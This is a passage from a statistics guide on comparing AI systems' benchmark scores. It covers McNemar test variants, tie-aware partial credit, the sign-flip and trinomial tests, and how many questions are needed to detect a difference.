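| Mid-p | 0.031 | 0.33 | 0.043 |
| Asymptotic | 0.025 | 0.32 | 0.041 |

Only the exact test and the continuity-corrected test that approximates it therefore require a lead of at least six questions. Under the mid-p test, a lead of five can be significant if all five discordant questions favour A. Under the asymptotic test, a lead of four is significant if all four favour A (z = 2, p = 0.046). At the seven counts in the table of smallest significant gaps, though, the mid-p test has the same cutoffs as the exact test. It helps only at some of the counts in between, such as 24, where it lowers the required lead from 12 to 10.

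**The exact unconditional test** covers every result that 130 questions could have produced, with any number of discordant questions, while the other versions treat that number as given. It ranks the results by the asymptotic z, so a 6–0 split counts as stronger evidence than a 15–10 split. The probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one depends on the unknown discordance rate in the population. The test computes this probability for every possible rate from 0 to 1 and takes the largest.

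Choosing the worst case guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 5%. The test can combine results from many different counts, so its p-values have much smaller jumps and its false-positive rate can come closer to 5%. However, the calculation is harder and the p-value is more difficult to explain. This is also the only version of the test whose p-value depends on how many questions the systems agreed on.

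### How the versions compare

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared all five versions at the 5% significance level. They calculated exact false-positive rates for 9,595 scenarios by listing every possible result. The scenarios combined 19 sample sizes from 10 to 100 pairs, 101 success rates from 0 to 100%, and five strengths of association between the two members of a pair. Both members always had the same success rate, so every significant result was a false positive.

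They also calculated power when the two success rates did differ. The last two columns give the number of pairs needed to detect a true difference with 80% power, averaged over 15 combinations of settings.

| Version | Mean false-positive rate | Highest rate | Pairs needed, difference of 15 points | Pairs needed, difference of 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.01% | 3.67% | 113 | 49 |
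| Continuity-corrected | 1.90% | 3.57% | 114 | 50 |
| Mid-p | 3.49% | 4.95% | 104 | 43 |
| Exact unconditional | 3.73% | 4.95% | 106 | 43 |
| Asymptotic | 4.30% | 5.37% | 103 | 42 |

The exact test's false-positive rate never came near 5%. The test needed 9% more pairs than the mid-p test to detect a difference of 15 points, and 14% more to detect one of 25 points, which is a noticeable expense when an expert has to write each question. The asymptotic test was the most powerful, but its false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though always by a small amount. Surprisingly, this happened more often in larger samples, in 52% of the scenarios with 65 to 100 pairs compared with 4% of those with 30 or fewer.

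Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact conditional test or the continuity-corrected test. They recommend the mid-p test or the exact unconditional test, and they accept the asymptotic test for anyone who can tolerate small but frequent violations of the 5% limit.

One of their examples, a study of 161 myeloma patients, is close in size to a 130-question test. During an extra course of treatment, 16 patients went into complete remission and 6 went out of it, which gives an exact p-value of 0.053 and a mid-p value of 0.035. Both values depend only on the 16–6 split, so they would be the same for two AI systems that disagreed on 22 questions, with one right on 16 and the other right on 6. That ten-question lead would be significant at the 0.05 level under the mid-p version but not under the exact version.

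The averages in the table give equal weight to success rates near 0 and 100%, where there are few discordant pairs and every version of the test is very cautious. Fagerland and colleagues say that typical studies would have false-positive rates closer to 5%. They also warn against using the numbers of pairs to plan a study, and the numbers above 100 are extrapolations. But for two equally good systems with a 19% discordance rate on 130 questions, the same kind of calculation gives a similar ranking: about 3% for the exact test, 4.5% for mid-p and 5.3% for the asymptotic test.

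The tests differ less on larger question sets. Kotawala simulated comparisons on 500 questions, with true score differences chosen so that a test should have about 80% power. The median power was 76% for the exact and continuity-corrected tests and 79% for the mid-p and asymptotic tests.

Researchers who evaluate AI systems have not settled on one version of the test. Srinivasan and Menzies use the exact test, as do Siu and colleagues. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating clinical AI, says that the mid-p version is often preferred for small and moderate samples. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the continuity-corrected test to compare 19 models. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows a common rule of using the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant cases and the continuity correction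 for 25 or more.

That rule does little harm but has little benefit. The continuity-corrected test approximates the exact one, so it is just as overcautious. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) finds the two tests almost identical when each system wins more than 50 discordant questions. On a 130-question test, the systems would have to disagree on more than 100 questions to meet that condition. The two tests are already close when the discordant questions split 15–10, but a computer gives the exact value just as quickly, so there is little reason left to approximate it.

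### The case for the exact test

The best argument for the exact test is that its false-positive rate is guaranteed to be at most 5% for any given number of discordant questions. The mid-p test has no such guarantee. Its rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios because Fagerland and colleagues averaged over the possible numbers of discordant pairs, so low rates at some numbers offset high rates at others.

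The mid-p test's false-positive rate can exceed 5% for particular numbers of questions where the systems differ. If two equally good systems differ on exactly five questions, one or the other will win all five about once in 16 times. Every such result is significant under the mid-p test, so its false-positive rate is 6.25%. With 24 differing questions, the rate is 6.4%. The asymptotic test has a rate of 12.5% with four differing questions.

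Whether this matters depends on which repeated comparisons the error rate should cover. A benchmark organiser who will run hundreds of comparisons can reasonably care about the average error rate over all of them, and the mid-p test does well by that standard. Someone with a single comparison already knows that it produced five discordant questions, so an average that includes comparisons with 30 is less reassuring.

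The number of discordant items is often small. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of how the phrasing of a request affects email agents, includes 114 paired comparisons on one of its datasets. The median number of discordant items was 18, and 20 comparisons had fewer than ten. The study uses the exact test for this reason and advises against the bootstrap, which would treat a few changes in the same direction as a stable average.

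The bootstrap can give a p-value that is far too small, as the example of A and B shows. If A wins all five discordant questions, a resampled set of 130 shows no lead for A only if it includes none of those five, which has a probability of (125/130)^130, or 0.6%. Doubling this gives a p-value of 0.012, about a fifth of the exact value. The bootstrap never generates a set in which B wins a question that A misses, because the original data contain no such question.

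For a planned comparison of two systems on 130 questions, the mid-p test is a sensible default when there are at least ten or so discordant questions. It detects real differences more often than the exact test, and its error rate is close to the stated one. With fewer discordant questions, the more conservative exact test seems right, since the ranking would depend on only a few questions. Analysts should choose the version before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one that gives the answer they want. If they publish the four counts, readers can calculate any version themselves.

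Significance tests can disagree even on very large benchmarks. Kotawala analysed a 10,042-question version of HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark in which systems choose the most plausible continuation of a short text. Gemma-7B scored 0.46 points higher than Llama-3-8B. Gemma alone was right on 295 questions and Llama alone on 249. The difference was significant at the 0.05 level by the asymptotic and mid-p tests (both p = 0.049) but not by the exact test (p = 0.054). A bootstrap interval for the difference included zero.

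If Gemma had missed one more of its 295 questions, all the p-values would have been above 0.05. P-values of 0.049 and 0.054 are almost identical evidence for a difference, so if a leaderboard reported one as a win and the other as a tie, those labels would reflect the choice of test more than a difference between the two models.

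## Partial credit when answer options tie

The significance tests so far assume that a system gives one answer to each question and that the answer is either right or wrong. In some evaluations, though, the system scores every option, and a program takes the highest-scoring one as its answer. If two options tie for the highest score, the marking program needs a rule for marking the question.

Suppose that when A takes the 130-question test, the correct option has the highest score on 90 questions, ties for highest with one wrong option on 16, and scores below a wrong option on the other 24. If each tie earns half a point, A's total is 90 + 8 = 98, as before. B gave a single answer to every question and got 93 right.

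### How ties arise

Evaluators sometimes show a model one option at a time and ask for a rating, so that the order of the options can't influence the answer. Models tend to use few of the available ratings. *ReactionBench* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which part of a video a viewer is reacting to. In a preliminary comparison, seven models rated each of four candidate segments from 1 to 10 in separate calls. Two or more segments tied for the highest rating on 52% to 81% of the 150 questions, depending on the model.

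A finer rating scale reduces ties only if the model uses the extra values. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) asked four models to rate each option from 0 to 100 on 1,140 MMLU questions. For three of the models, at least 99% of the ratings were multiples of 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave finer ratings, and its highest rating was tied on 6.2% of questions, compared with 14.9% for GPT-4.1 mini, 22.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 26.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

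Rounding can also create ties. To save memory and time, many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so probabilities of 0.971 and 0.973 both become 0.9727. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (Yang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in models that rank documents by relevance to a query. On one dataset, a model running in BF16 produced so many ties that its ranking score could vary by 25.6 points out of 100, depending on the order of the tied documents. Using 32-bit numbers for just the last step of the calculation reduced the range to 1.1 points.

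Ties caused by rounding are worth breaking with the unrounded scores, which differ between the options. But when a model gives two options a rating of 80, there is usually no more precise rating to recover, so the evaluator has to decide how to mark the question.

### Rules for marking a tied question

The simplest rule counts every tie as wrong. Under this rule, a system that rates all four options equally on every question scores 0%, although guessing at random would score about 25%.

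Another common rule picks whichever tied option comes first. Programmers often apply it without meaning to, since many standard functions for finding a maximum return the first one. The rule does little harm if the options are in random order. But if the data file lists the correct option first, every tie that includes it is scored as correct, and a system that rates all options equally scores 100%.

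This has happened in research on recommender systems, where a program often has to rank one correct item against many wrong ones. *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?* (Ma and Cheng, 2026) found that several recent methods squeezed their scores into a narrow range, which created many ties, while the evaluation code listed the correct item first. One method ranked the correct item at the top in 97% of cases if ties were broken in its favor and in none if they were broken against it. *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on 30,000 cases from Amazon. One ranking score fell from 0.85 when tied items kept their stored order to 0.17 when their order no longer depended on storage.

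A program can also break each tie at random. A has 16 ties, so this is equivalent to 16 tosses of a fair coin. Each toss has variance 1/4, so the number of ties A wins has variance 4 and a standard deviation of 2 questions. A's total averages 98 and falls between 94 and 102 about 98% of the time. A has about a 1% chance of scoring no higher than B, even though neither system has changed.

Some programs instead break ties with a hash, a fixed scrambling of the question and option labels. The result is the same every time, but it is still only one of the results that random tie-breaking could have given. Hanna and Feng used this method.

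Tie-aware credit removes the randomness of tie-breaking from the score. If the correct option is one of k options tied for the highest score, the question earns 1/k of a point; otherwise it earns nothing. A random pick among the k options is right with probability 1/k, so that is also the question's average score under random tie-breaking. Averages add up across questions, so the tie-aware total exactly equals the expected total under random tie-breaking. Guo and colleagues derive a more general formula for rankings, which reduces to this rule when only the top place counts. They checked the formula by breaking the ties in the Amazon data with 100 different hashes. The ranking score averaged 0.1694, and the formula gave 0.1693.

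The last option is to drop tied questions. That leaves A with 90 right out of 114, or 78.9%, but the score is hard to compare with other systems' scores, since each system ties on different questions. Dropping ties also inflates the scores of systems that tie often, because ties are more common on questions that are hard for the system. In Hanna and Feng's study, accuracy was between 31% and 56% on tied questions and between 64% and 97% on the rest.

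| Rule | A's score | Compared with B's 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Ties count as wrong | 90 of 130 (69.2%) | 3 behind |
| First option wins, correct option always first | 106 of 130 (81.5%) | 13 ahead |
| Random or hashed choice | 98 on average, standard deviation 2 | 5 ahead on average |
| 1/k credit | 98 of 130 (75.4%) | 5 ahead |
| Tied questions dropped | 90 of 114 (78.9%) | B needs rescoring on the same 114 |

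The range from 69.2% to 81.5% is more than three times the gap between A and B, and it comes entirely from the marking.

Tie-aware credit estimates how often a system would be right if it had to choose one answer. Some schemes instead ask for something other than a single answer, and *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) borrows several of these from education research. In one, which rewards partial knowledge for its own sake, the system lists the options it believes are wrong and earns a share of the point for each wrong option it eliminates. A system that narrows four options down to two would earn two thirds of a point under this scheme, but only half a point for a two-way tie under tie-aware credit.

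That makes 1/k credit the natural default for estimating accuracy. An evaluator testing a finished product that has its own way of breaking ties might prefer to score it that way, provided the order of the options is random. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting how often ties occur and how they were broken, whichever rule the evaluator chooses. If the ties can change the result, they also recommend reporting the score under a second rule.

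### How much the rule changes real scores

In the *ReactionBench* comparison, the choice of rule changed both the scores and the order of the models:

| Model | Questions with a tie | Ties count as wrong | 1/k credit | Ties dropped | Questions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.0% | 20.0% | 37.8% | 41.7% | 72 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.7% | 20.7% | 39.2% | 62.0% | 50 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 66.7% | 18.7% | 38.7% | 56.0% | 50 |
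| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 62.7% | 14.7% | 34.9% | 39.3% | 56 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 64.7% | 14.0% | 30.3% | 39.6% | 53 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 13.3% | 32.6% | 50.0% | 40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 81.3% | 9.3% | 30.7% | 50.0% | 28 |

All seven models score below the 25% expected from guessing if ties count as wrong, and above it with 1/k credit. GPT-5 ranks second when ties count as wrong, third with 1/k credit, and fifth when ties are dropped. It ranks lower with ties dropped partly because it tied least often and so kept more of the difficult questions. Qwen3.6-27B's 50% score with ties dropped is based on 14 right answers out of 28, so its standard error is more than 9 points.

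Zhao and colleagues used the comparison to choose a format for the real test, and they don't treat any of these numbers as benchmark scores. In the format they chose, the model sees all four segments at once and must name one. This rules out ties but lets option order influence the answer again. When Hanna and Feng gave their four models ordinary multiple-choice questions from MMLU, rotating the options changed the answer on 20% to 55% of the questions, depending on the model. Rating options one at a time has a different drawback, since a model can't sensibly judge "all of the above" without seeing the other options. On the 78 MMLU questions with an option of that type, the models scored 12 to 23 points lower with separate ratings than with the ordinary format.

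Hanna and Feng also report the range of scores that different ways of breaking ties could produce. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, accuracy could range from 59.56% to 78.33%, and breaking ties with their hash gave 67.54%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it could range from 47.02% to 68.25%.

The ranking can depend on how ties are scored, even when the same rule applies to every system. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the correct option the highest rating outright on 83.9% of the MMLU questions, compared with 77.4% for GPT-4.1 mini, so Claude leads by 6.5 points if ties count as wrong. But the correct option tied for the highest rating on another 12.7% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 4.9% for Claude. If those ties count as correct, GPT-4.1 mini leads by about a point, 90.1% to 88.8%.

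### The standard error of tie-aware credit

Random tie-breaking adds noise that tie-aware credit leaves out, so a tie-aware score has a smaller standard error. To see by how much, let S be the credit on one question, which can be 0, 1 or a fraction such as 1/2, and let μ be its mean. The variance of S is E[S²] − μ². Because S² = S − S(1 − S), the average of S² is μ − E[S(1 − S)], and therefore

Var(S) = μ(1 − μ) − E[S(1 − S)]

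The first term is the variance of a right-or-wrong score with the same mean. The second is the reduction in variance from partial credit. It is zero on questions that earn 0 or 1, and (k − 1)/k² on a question that earns 1/k, which is 1/4 for a two-way tie.

For A, μ is 98/130, so the first term is 0.1856. With 16 ties, the second term is (16/130) × 1/4 = 0.0308, and subtracting it leaves a variance of 0.1548. The standard error is √(0.1548/130), or 3.45 points, compared with 3.78 if every answer were right or wrong.

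This is the identity used earlier to split a score's variance into differences between questions and variation between repeated answers. Here the repeated answers are coin tosses, and tie-aware credit replaces each toss with its average. The variance of A's total, measured in questions, falls from 24.1 to 20.1, and the difference of 4 is the variance of the 16 tosses. With random tie-breaking, the test would need about 156 questions, or about 26 more, to measure A's score as precisely.

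Software that assumes every answer is either right or wrong does not account for partial credit. For a score of 98 out of 130, the usual binomial formula gives a standard error of 3.78 percentage points, which makes the error bars slightly too wide. That mistake is fairly harmless, but using such software to test the gap between two systems is more of a problem.

### Why fractional credit needs a different test

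The exact McNemar test works because every discordant question changes the gap by exactly one. With partial credit, a question can also change the gap by a fraction such as 1/2, but the binomial formula applies only to whole numbers of wins.

Counting any higher score on a question as a full win doesn't fix this, because the test would then be based on the number of questions won, while the published scores are based on total credit. If A leads by half a point on each of 12 questions and trails by a full point on each of 7, A has more wins but a total that is one point lower.

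Breaking the ties first and then running the usual test isn't a good solution either, as A and B show. Suppose their answers compare like this:

| A's credit | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 13 | 90 |
| 1/2 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 93 | 37 | 130 |

If ties count as wrong, A alone is right on 13 questions and B alone on 16, so B leads by 3 and the exact p-value is 0.71. If A wins every tie, the split is 21–8 in A's favour, with a p-value of 0.024. One analyst could therefore report that B is slightly ahead, and another, using the same answers, that A is significantly better.

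### The sign-flip test

The sign-flip test works directly with fractional scores. If there is no real difference between the systems, each question's difference in credit was equally likely to favor either one. The test goes through every combination of signs for these differences and counts how many give a total at least as large as the observed total.

1. For each question, subtract B's credit from A's.
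2. Add up the differences. This total is the gap in questions, 5 for A and B.
3. Set aside the questions with a difference of zero, since reversing their sign does nothing. Call the number that remain m.
4. Reverse the signs of the remaining differences in every possible combination, and calculate the total each time. There are 2^m combinations, including the real one.
5. The two-sided p-value is the share of combinations whose total is at least as far from zero as the real total.

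A test with only four differing questions is small enough to work by hand. If the differences are +1, +1, +1/2 and −1/2, the total is 2. Of the 16 possible combinations of signs, three give a total of 2 or more: the observed one, the one that swaps the signs of the two halves, and the one in which all four differences are positive. Another three give a total of −2 or less, so the p-value is 6/16, or 0.375.

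In the example above, A and B differ on 37 questions, 16 of which count for half a point because they involve one of A's ties. A program can account for all of the roughly 137 billion combinations without listing them, by taking the questions one at a time and keeping a running count of how many combinations lead to each total. This gives p = 0.37, between the two values that came from breaking the ties in opposite directions. When the differences take many different values, the usual shortcut is to draw a large random sample of combinations, such as 100,000, and include the real one in the count so that the p-value can't be zero.

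If every answer is either right or wrong, all the remaining differences are +1 or −1. The total then depends only on how many are positive, and under random sign flips that number follows the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in fair coin tosses. The sign-flip test therefore gives the same p-value as the exact McNemar test, so an evaluator can use it for scoring with or without partial credit.

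### Smaller gaps can be significant

The sign-flip test, like the McNemar test, needs at least six differing questions to reach significance, but the scores on those questions can differ by less than a full point. If A gains half a point on each of six questions and loses nothing on the rest, p = 0.031 and the gap is 3 questions, or 2.3 percentage points.

A significant result therefore requires the systems to differ on at least six questions, but the 4.6-point minimum gap applies only to right-or-wrong scoring. A reader who sees totals of 98 and 93 can't rule out a significant result without knowing whether the scores include partial credit. Suppose A got 90 questions right and earned half a point for ties on 16 others, while B got the same 90 right plus 3 of those 16. The totals are 98 and 93, and the systems differ by half a point on each of the 16 questions, 13 in A's favour and 3 in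 B's, which gives p = 0.021.

With partial credit, the sign-flip test needs a stronger assumption than the McNemar test does. It assumes that, if there is no real difference between the systems, a gain of a given size is as likely as a loss of the same size. Equal true accuracy guarantees this when answers are either right or wrong, but not with partial credit, because one system could make frequent small gains and rare large losses that average out to zero.

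For example, suppose that on questions where the systems differ, A gains half a point two times out of three and loses a full point one time out of three. The average difference is zero. But if there are six such questions, A gains on all of them about 8.8% of the time, which produces a significant result in A's favor. Adding the rare cases in which B wins all six brings the false-positive rate to 8.9%, instead of at most 5%. The problem fades as the number of differing questions grows, because the reversed totals have about the right spread even when gains and losses have different sizes. With fewer than ten or so differing questions, the individual differences are worth looking at before trusting the p-value.

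### Questions on which both systems score the same

An option tie occurs within one system's answer. Statisticians also use "tie" for an equal outcome between two systems, such as when both get a question right. Both kinds of tie occur when A and B each earn half a point on a question.

The McNemar and sign-flip tests ignore ties, the questions on which both systems score the same. Very strong evidence of a difference can disappear if ties are instead counted as half a win for each system and the total is tested over all the questions, as some analysts do to avoid wasting data. Suppose A alone is right on 20 questions, B alone is right on 5, and the other 105 are ties. The exact test on the 25 discordant questions gives p = 0.004. Splitting the ties evenly gives A 72.5 wins out of 130, and testing that against one half gives p ≈ 0.19.

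The error is in the standard deviation used to judge A's lead, not in the half-wins, which leave the lead at 15 (72.5 − 57.5 or 20 − 5). A test on all 130 questions treats each one as an independent coin toss, which gives a standard deviation of √130, or about 11.4. But the 105 tied questions add no variance, because each system gets exactly half a win on them. The correct standard deviation is √25, or 5, so a lead of 15 is three standard deviations.

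The mistake gets worse as a test gets longer. If the same 20–5 split came from 1,300 questions, splitting the ties evenly would give p ≈ 0.68, while the exact p-value would still be 0.004.

Bian, McAleer and Wong (2010), in *A Trinomial Test for Paired Data When There are Many Ties*, trace the method of splitting equal outcomes to a 1946 paper by Dixon and Mood. They note that many textbooks drop equal outcomes instead because splitting them loses power. Another early method was to assign each equal outcome to one side at random. Putter and Hemelrijk proved in the 1950s that this is always worse than a method without the random step.

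Half-wins are still useful for describing a result. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026) tests whether models that read images can interpret financial charts. It gives a model pairs of charts that differ in one meaningful detail and scores whether the forecast moves in the right direction, counting an unchanged forecast as one half. The models with openly available weights gave identical forecasts for 86% to 96% of the pairs, so their scores were close to one half almost automatically.

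The paper gives 0.075 as the smallest detectable departure from one half with 351 pairs. That figure assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 per pair, as for a fair coin, which is correct only if no pair has identical forecasts. If 90% of pairs do, the standard deviation is 0.5 × √0.1, or 0.16, and the same formula gives about 0.024. The test is therefore considerably more sensitive than stated for models with that many ties.

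### The trinomial test

Bian and colleagues propose another way to include equal outcomes. Their trinomial test gives each question three possible results: a win for A, a win for B, or an equal outcome. If there is no real difference, the two kinds of win have the same probability, (1 − p₀)/2, where p₀ is the probability of an equal outcome. The test statistic is A's lead, wins minus losses. The probability of a lead of exactly d on n questions is

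P(lead = d) = Σ n! / ( (d + j)! · j! · (n − d − 2j)! ) · ((1 − p₀)/2)^(d + 2j) · p₀^(n − d − 2j)

where j is the number of losses, and the sum runs from j = 0 to the largest whole number not above (n − d)/2. Nobody knows p₀, so the test uses the observed share of equal outcomes.

In the original right-or-wrong comparison, A did better on 15 questions, B did better on 10, and they tied on 105. The trinomial test, with p₀ = 105/130, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.37, compared with 0.42 on the exact McNemar test. For a 5–0 split with the other 125 questions tied, the trinomial test gives 0.044, compared with 0.063 on the exact test.

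Bian and colleagues argue that the sign test, which is the same as the exact McNemar test for right-or-wrong answers, loses power by ignoring ties. They ran 100,000 simulations with ten pairs, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. In one case, an average of 50% of pairs were tied, 40% favoured the better system and 10% favoured the other. The sign test then detected the difference 18.5% of the time, and the trinomial test detected it 31.2% of the time.

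That is a large improvement, but part of it comes from a higher false-positive rate. Their simulations include a case in which half the outcomes are ties and the rest are equally likely to favour either side, so there is no difference to detect. The sign test was significant in 1.3% of those simulations and the trinomial test in 3.3%. With ten pairs, six wins and one loss, or four wins and no losses, are the only results that are significant on one test but not the other. Both have a one-sided p-value of 0.0625 on the sign test, just above the cutoff. Both are significant on the trinomial test, whose false-positive rate still stays below 5% in this case.

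The gain arises because the sign test is too conservative on small samples, a problem the mid-p test also corrects. The equal outcomes are not evidence about which system is better.

The paper also claims a substantial gain in large samples, which its own formulas don't support. The theorem applies only when the power is below 50%. Above that, the same formulas give the trinomial test slightly less power than the sign test. For a one-sided test with 25 differing questions out of 130, they give a power of 25.9% for the trinomial test and 25.5% for the sign test if the better system wins 60% of the differing questions. If it wins 70%, the power is 64% for the trinomial test and 65% for the sign test.

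For right-or-wrong answers, the trinomial test is a reasonable alternative to the mid-p test. Like the mid-p test, it does not guarantee an error rate below 5%. Its error rate depends on an estimate of p₀, which Bian and colleagues acknowledge adds randomness. The exact unconditional test avoids this problem. The trinomial test is less suitable for tie-aware credit because it counts a half-point gain as a full win, whereas the sign-flip test uses the actual size of each difference.

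## The smallest difference a test set can detect

For A and B, the smallest observed gap that is significant is 11 questions, or 8.5 points. The test would not reliably detect a true lead of that size. If A's true lead were exactly 8.5 points, the observed gap would fall below 8.5 points about half the time because of the choice of questions, and the test would usually miss the difference in those cases.

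The minimum detectable difference, which allows for that bad luck, is the smallest true difference that has a stated chance of producing a significant result. That chance is called the power, and here it is 80%. Someone deciding how many questions to write needs this figure. For reading a finished comparison, the smallest significant gap is the right one.

### The formula for shared questions

Each question gets a value of +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the gap between the two scores. The squared values average d, the discordance rate, so the variance of a single value is d − δ², where δ is the true difference. For a true difference of 10 points, δ² is only 0.01, so planners usually drop it. The standard error of the gap on n questions is then about √(d/n).

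To be significant at the 0.05 level, the observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true difference of exactly that size would reach significance half the time. On a normal curve, 80% of the area lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, so the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

minimum detectable difference ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(d/n) = 2.80 × √(d/n)

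For a 130-question test, the two thresholds compare like this:

| Discordance rate | Discordant questions | Smallest significant gap | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 6.9 points | 7.8 points |
| 19% (A and B) | 25 | 8.5 points | 10.8 points |
| 20% | 26 | 9.2 points | 11.0 points |
| 30% | 39 | 11.5 points | 13.5 points |

If A's true lead over B were 3.8 points, the difference would be significant on a test of this size only about one time in six. For 90% power, the multiplier rises from 2.80 to 3.24, which raises the detectable difference for systems like A and B to 12.5 points.

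The formula is an approximation that slightly understates the difference needed for the exact McNemar test. With a discordance rate of 20%, the exact test on 130 questions detects a true difference of 11.0 points about 76% of the time. To reach 80%, the difference must be about half a point larger. Keeping the δ² term in the formula only changes its result from 11.0 points to 10.9.

The same formula covers comparisons that use only the totals. Two systems that are each right 75% of the time, with no relation between their answers, would disagree on 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of questions. Using 37.5% for d gives a minimum detectable difference of 15 points, the same as for two systems that took separate 130-question tests. The smallest difference that a single set of 130 questions can detect is therefore 11 points if the analyst has the individual answers and 15 points if the analyst has only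 the totals.

### Where the formula fails

For a discordance rate of 5% on 130 questions, the formula gives 5.5 points, which is impossible because A's true lead can't exceed the share of questions on which the two systems differ. Restoring the δ² term only lowers the result to 5.4 points.

The formula fails in this way when d is below 7.85/n, that is, when the test is likely to contain fewer than about eight discordant questions. With so few, the normal approximation is inaccurate, and the binomial distribution gives a better answer.

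A difference is easiest to detect when A is right on every discordant question. The true difference then equals d, and the number of discordant questions among 130 follows a binomial distribution with probability d. The exact test requires at least six of them for significance. If the true difference is 4.6 points, the test set will contain six discordant questions on average, but the probability of six or more is only a little over half. That probability reaches 80% when the true difference is about 6.0 points, for an average of 7.8 discordant questions.

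An exact test on 130 questions can't have 80% power for a true difference smaller than about 6 points, however closely the two systems' answers agree. The mid-p test can reach significance with five discordant questions, which lowers the limit to about 5.1 points.

Published power tables contain impossible values of this kind. *PolyRoute* (Khan and K S, 2026) presents a benchmark of 322 customer messages in 12 languages, in which systems choose which of three departments should handle each message. The paper uses a stricter significance level of 1%, so its multiplier is 3.42 instead of 2.80. Its table gives a detectable difference of 3.3 points for systems that disagree on 3% of the messages, but such systems can differ by at most 3 points.

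The top five fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of messages on average, and the formula gives a detectable difference of 3.6 points. The largest gap between any two of them is 2.8 points, so Khan and K S conclude that the test set can't resolve their order. The formula's result is at the limit of what is possible, because two systems' scores can't differ by more than their disagreement rate, but an exact calculation supports the same conclusion. Significance at the 1% level requires at least eight messages on which the two systems disagree, all favouring the same system, and that happens 80% of the time only if the true difference is about 3.2 points.

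The approximation matters more for a single language, which has about 26 messages. For systems that disagree on 25% of the messages, the table gives 34 points, while an exact calculation gives about 37 even in the best case. Such systems can differ by at most 25 points, so a test in one language could never reliably separate them. Khan and K S sensibly don't rank systems by language.

Another way to avoid the approximation is to fix the number of discordant questions and calculate how lopsided their split must be for the test to detect it. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment, does this for pairs of prompts. With nine discordant pairs, 80% power requires an underlying split of 91 to 9. A split of 75 to 25 becomes detectable only at about 30 discordant pairs. One of the protocol's tests, which looks for one-sided refusals, originally had 30 pairs in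 total. The designers increased this to 50 after the power calculation showed that the test could detect only flagrant bias.

For A and B, which had 25 discordant questions, the same calculation gives a smallest detectable split of 77% to 23%. The observed split was 60% to 40%.

Siu and colleagues report both thresholds for their groups of 45 scenario pairs. With ten discordant pairs, the smallest significant gap is 17.8 points and the minimum detectable difference is 18.5. If all 45 are discordant, they are 33.3 and 42.4 points.

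### How often two systems disagree

Anyone using the formula before running a test has to guess d. For two systems with the same accuracy p, it depends on the correlation r between their question scores:

d = 2p(1 − p)(1 − r)

At 75% accuracy, the correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 that Anthropic reported for leading models correspond to discordance rates of 26% down to 11%. On 130 questions, the minimum detectable difference falls from 12.6 points to 8.2 as the correlation rises. Smaller differences are detectable between similar systems because they get mostly the same questions right and wrong, so chance can affect the gap on fewer questions.

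This advantage is smaller than it appears, because similar systems also tend to have similar true accuracies. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) measured disagreement between language models and compressed versions that use less memory. Across 1,707 pairings of a model with a task, the median discordance rate was 12.0%, and the middle half of the rates ran from 6.4% to 22.5%. For 130 questions, the median rate implies a minimum detectable difference of 8.5 points. But the median change in accuracy was only about a fifth of the median discordance rate, or two to three points.

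An identical score doesn't mean that d is zero, either. Compression left the accuracy unchanged in 145 of the pairings, but in 128 of those the two versions answered different questions correctly.

The discordance rate d also does not simply follow a benchmark's difficulty. In Singh's data, GPQA was harder than MMLU, with the original models' median accuracy at 37% on GPQA and 49% on MMLU. Yet the median discordance rate was 4.8% on GPQA and 14.0% on MMLU. If those rates applied to a new comparison, detecting the same difference would take nearly three times as many MMLU questions as GPQA questions.

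Changing only the language of the questions can produce as much disagreement as changing the system. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) gave four models 433 questions in both Persian and English. Each model answered 13.6% to 19.6% of the questions correctly in only one language. The study could therefore detect a language effect of about 5 to 6 points but could not rule out a smaller one. With 130 questions and the same rates of disagreement, the smallest detectable effect would be 9 to 11 points.

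Some published disagreement rates are too high to use as d because they include questions that both models got wrong with different answers. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that models scoring above 60% gave different answers on 16% to 38% of MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 32% of GPQA questions. These rates are only an upper limit on the discordance rate.

A pilot is usually a better guide. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined every pair of systems submitted to the leaderboard for SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The pairs' agreement rates on the development questions predicted those on the test questions, with a correlation of 0.99. Where no pilot is possible, they suggest using earlier results or a moderate assumption. Repeating the calculation for several values of d also helps, since nobody knows the right one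 in advance.

### How many questions are needed

Solving the formula for n gives the number of questions required to detect a true difference of δ:

n ≈ 7.85 × d/δ²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions.

| True difference | d = 10% | d = 20% | d = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
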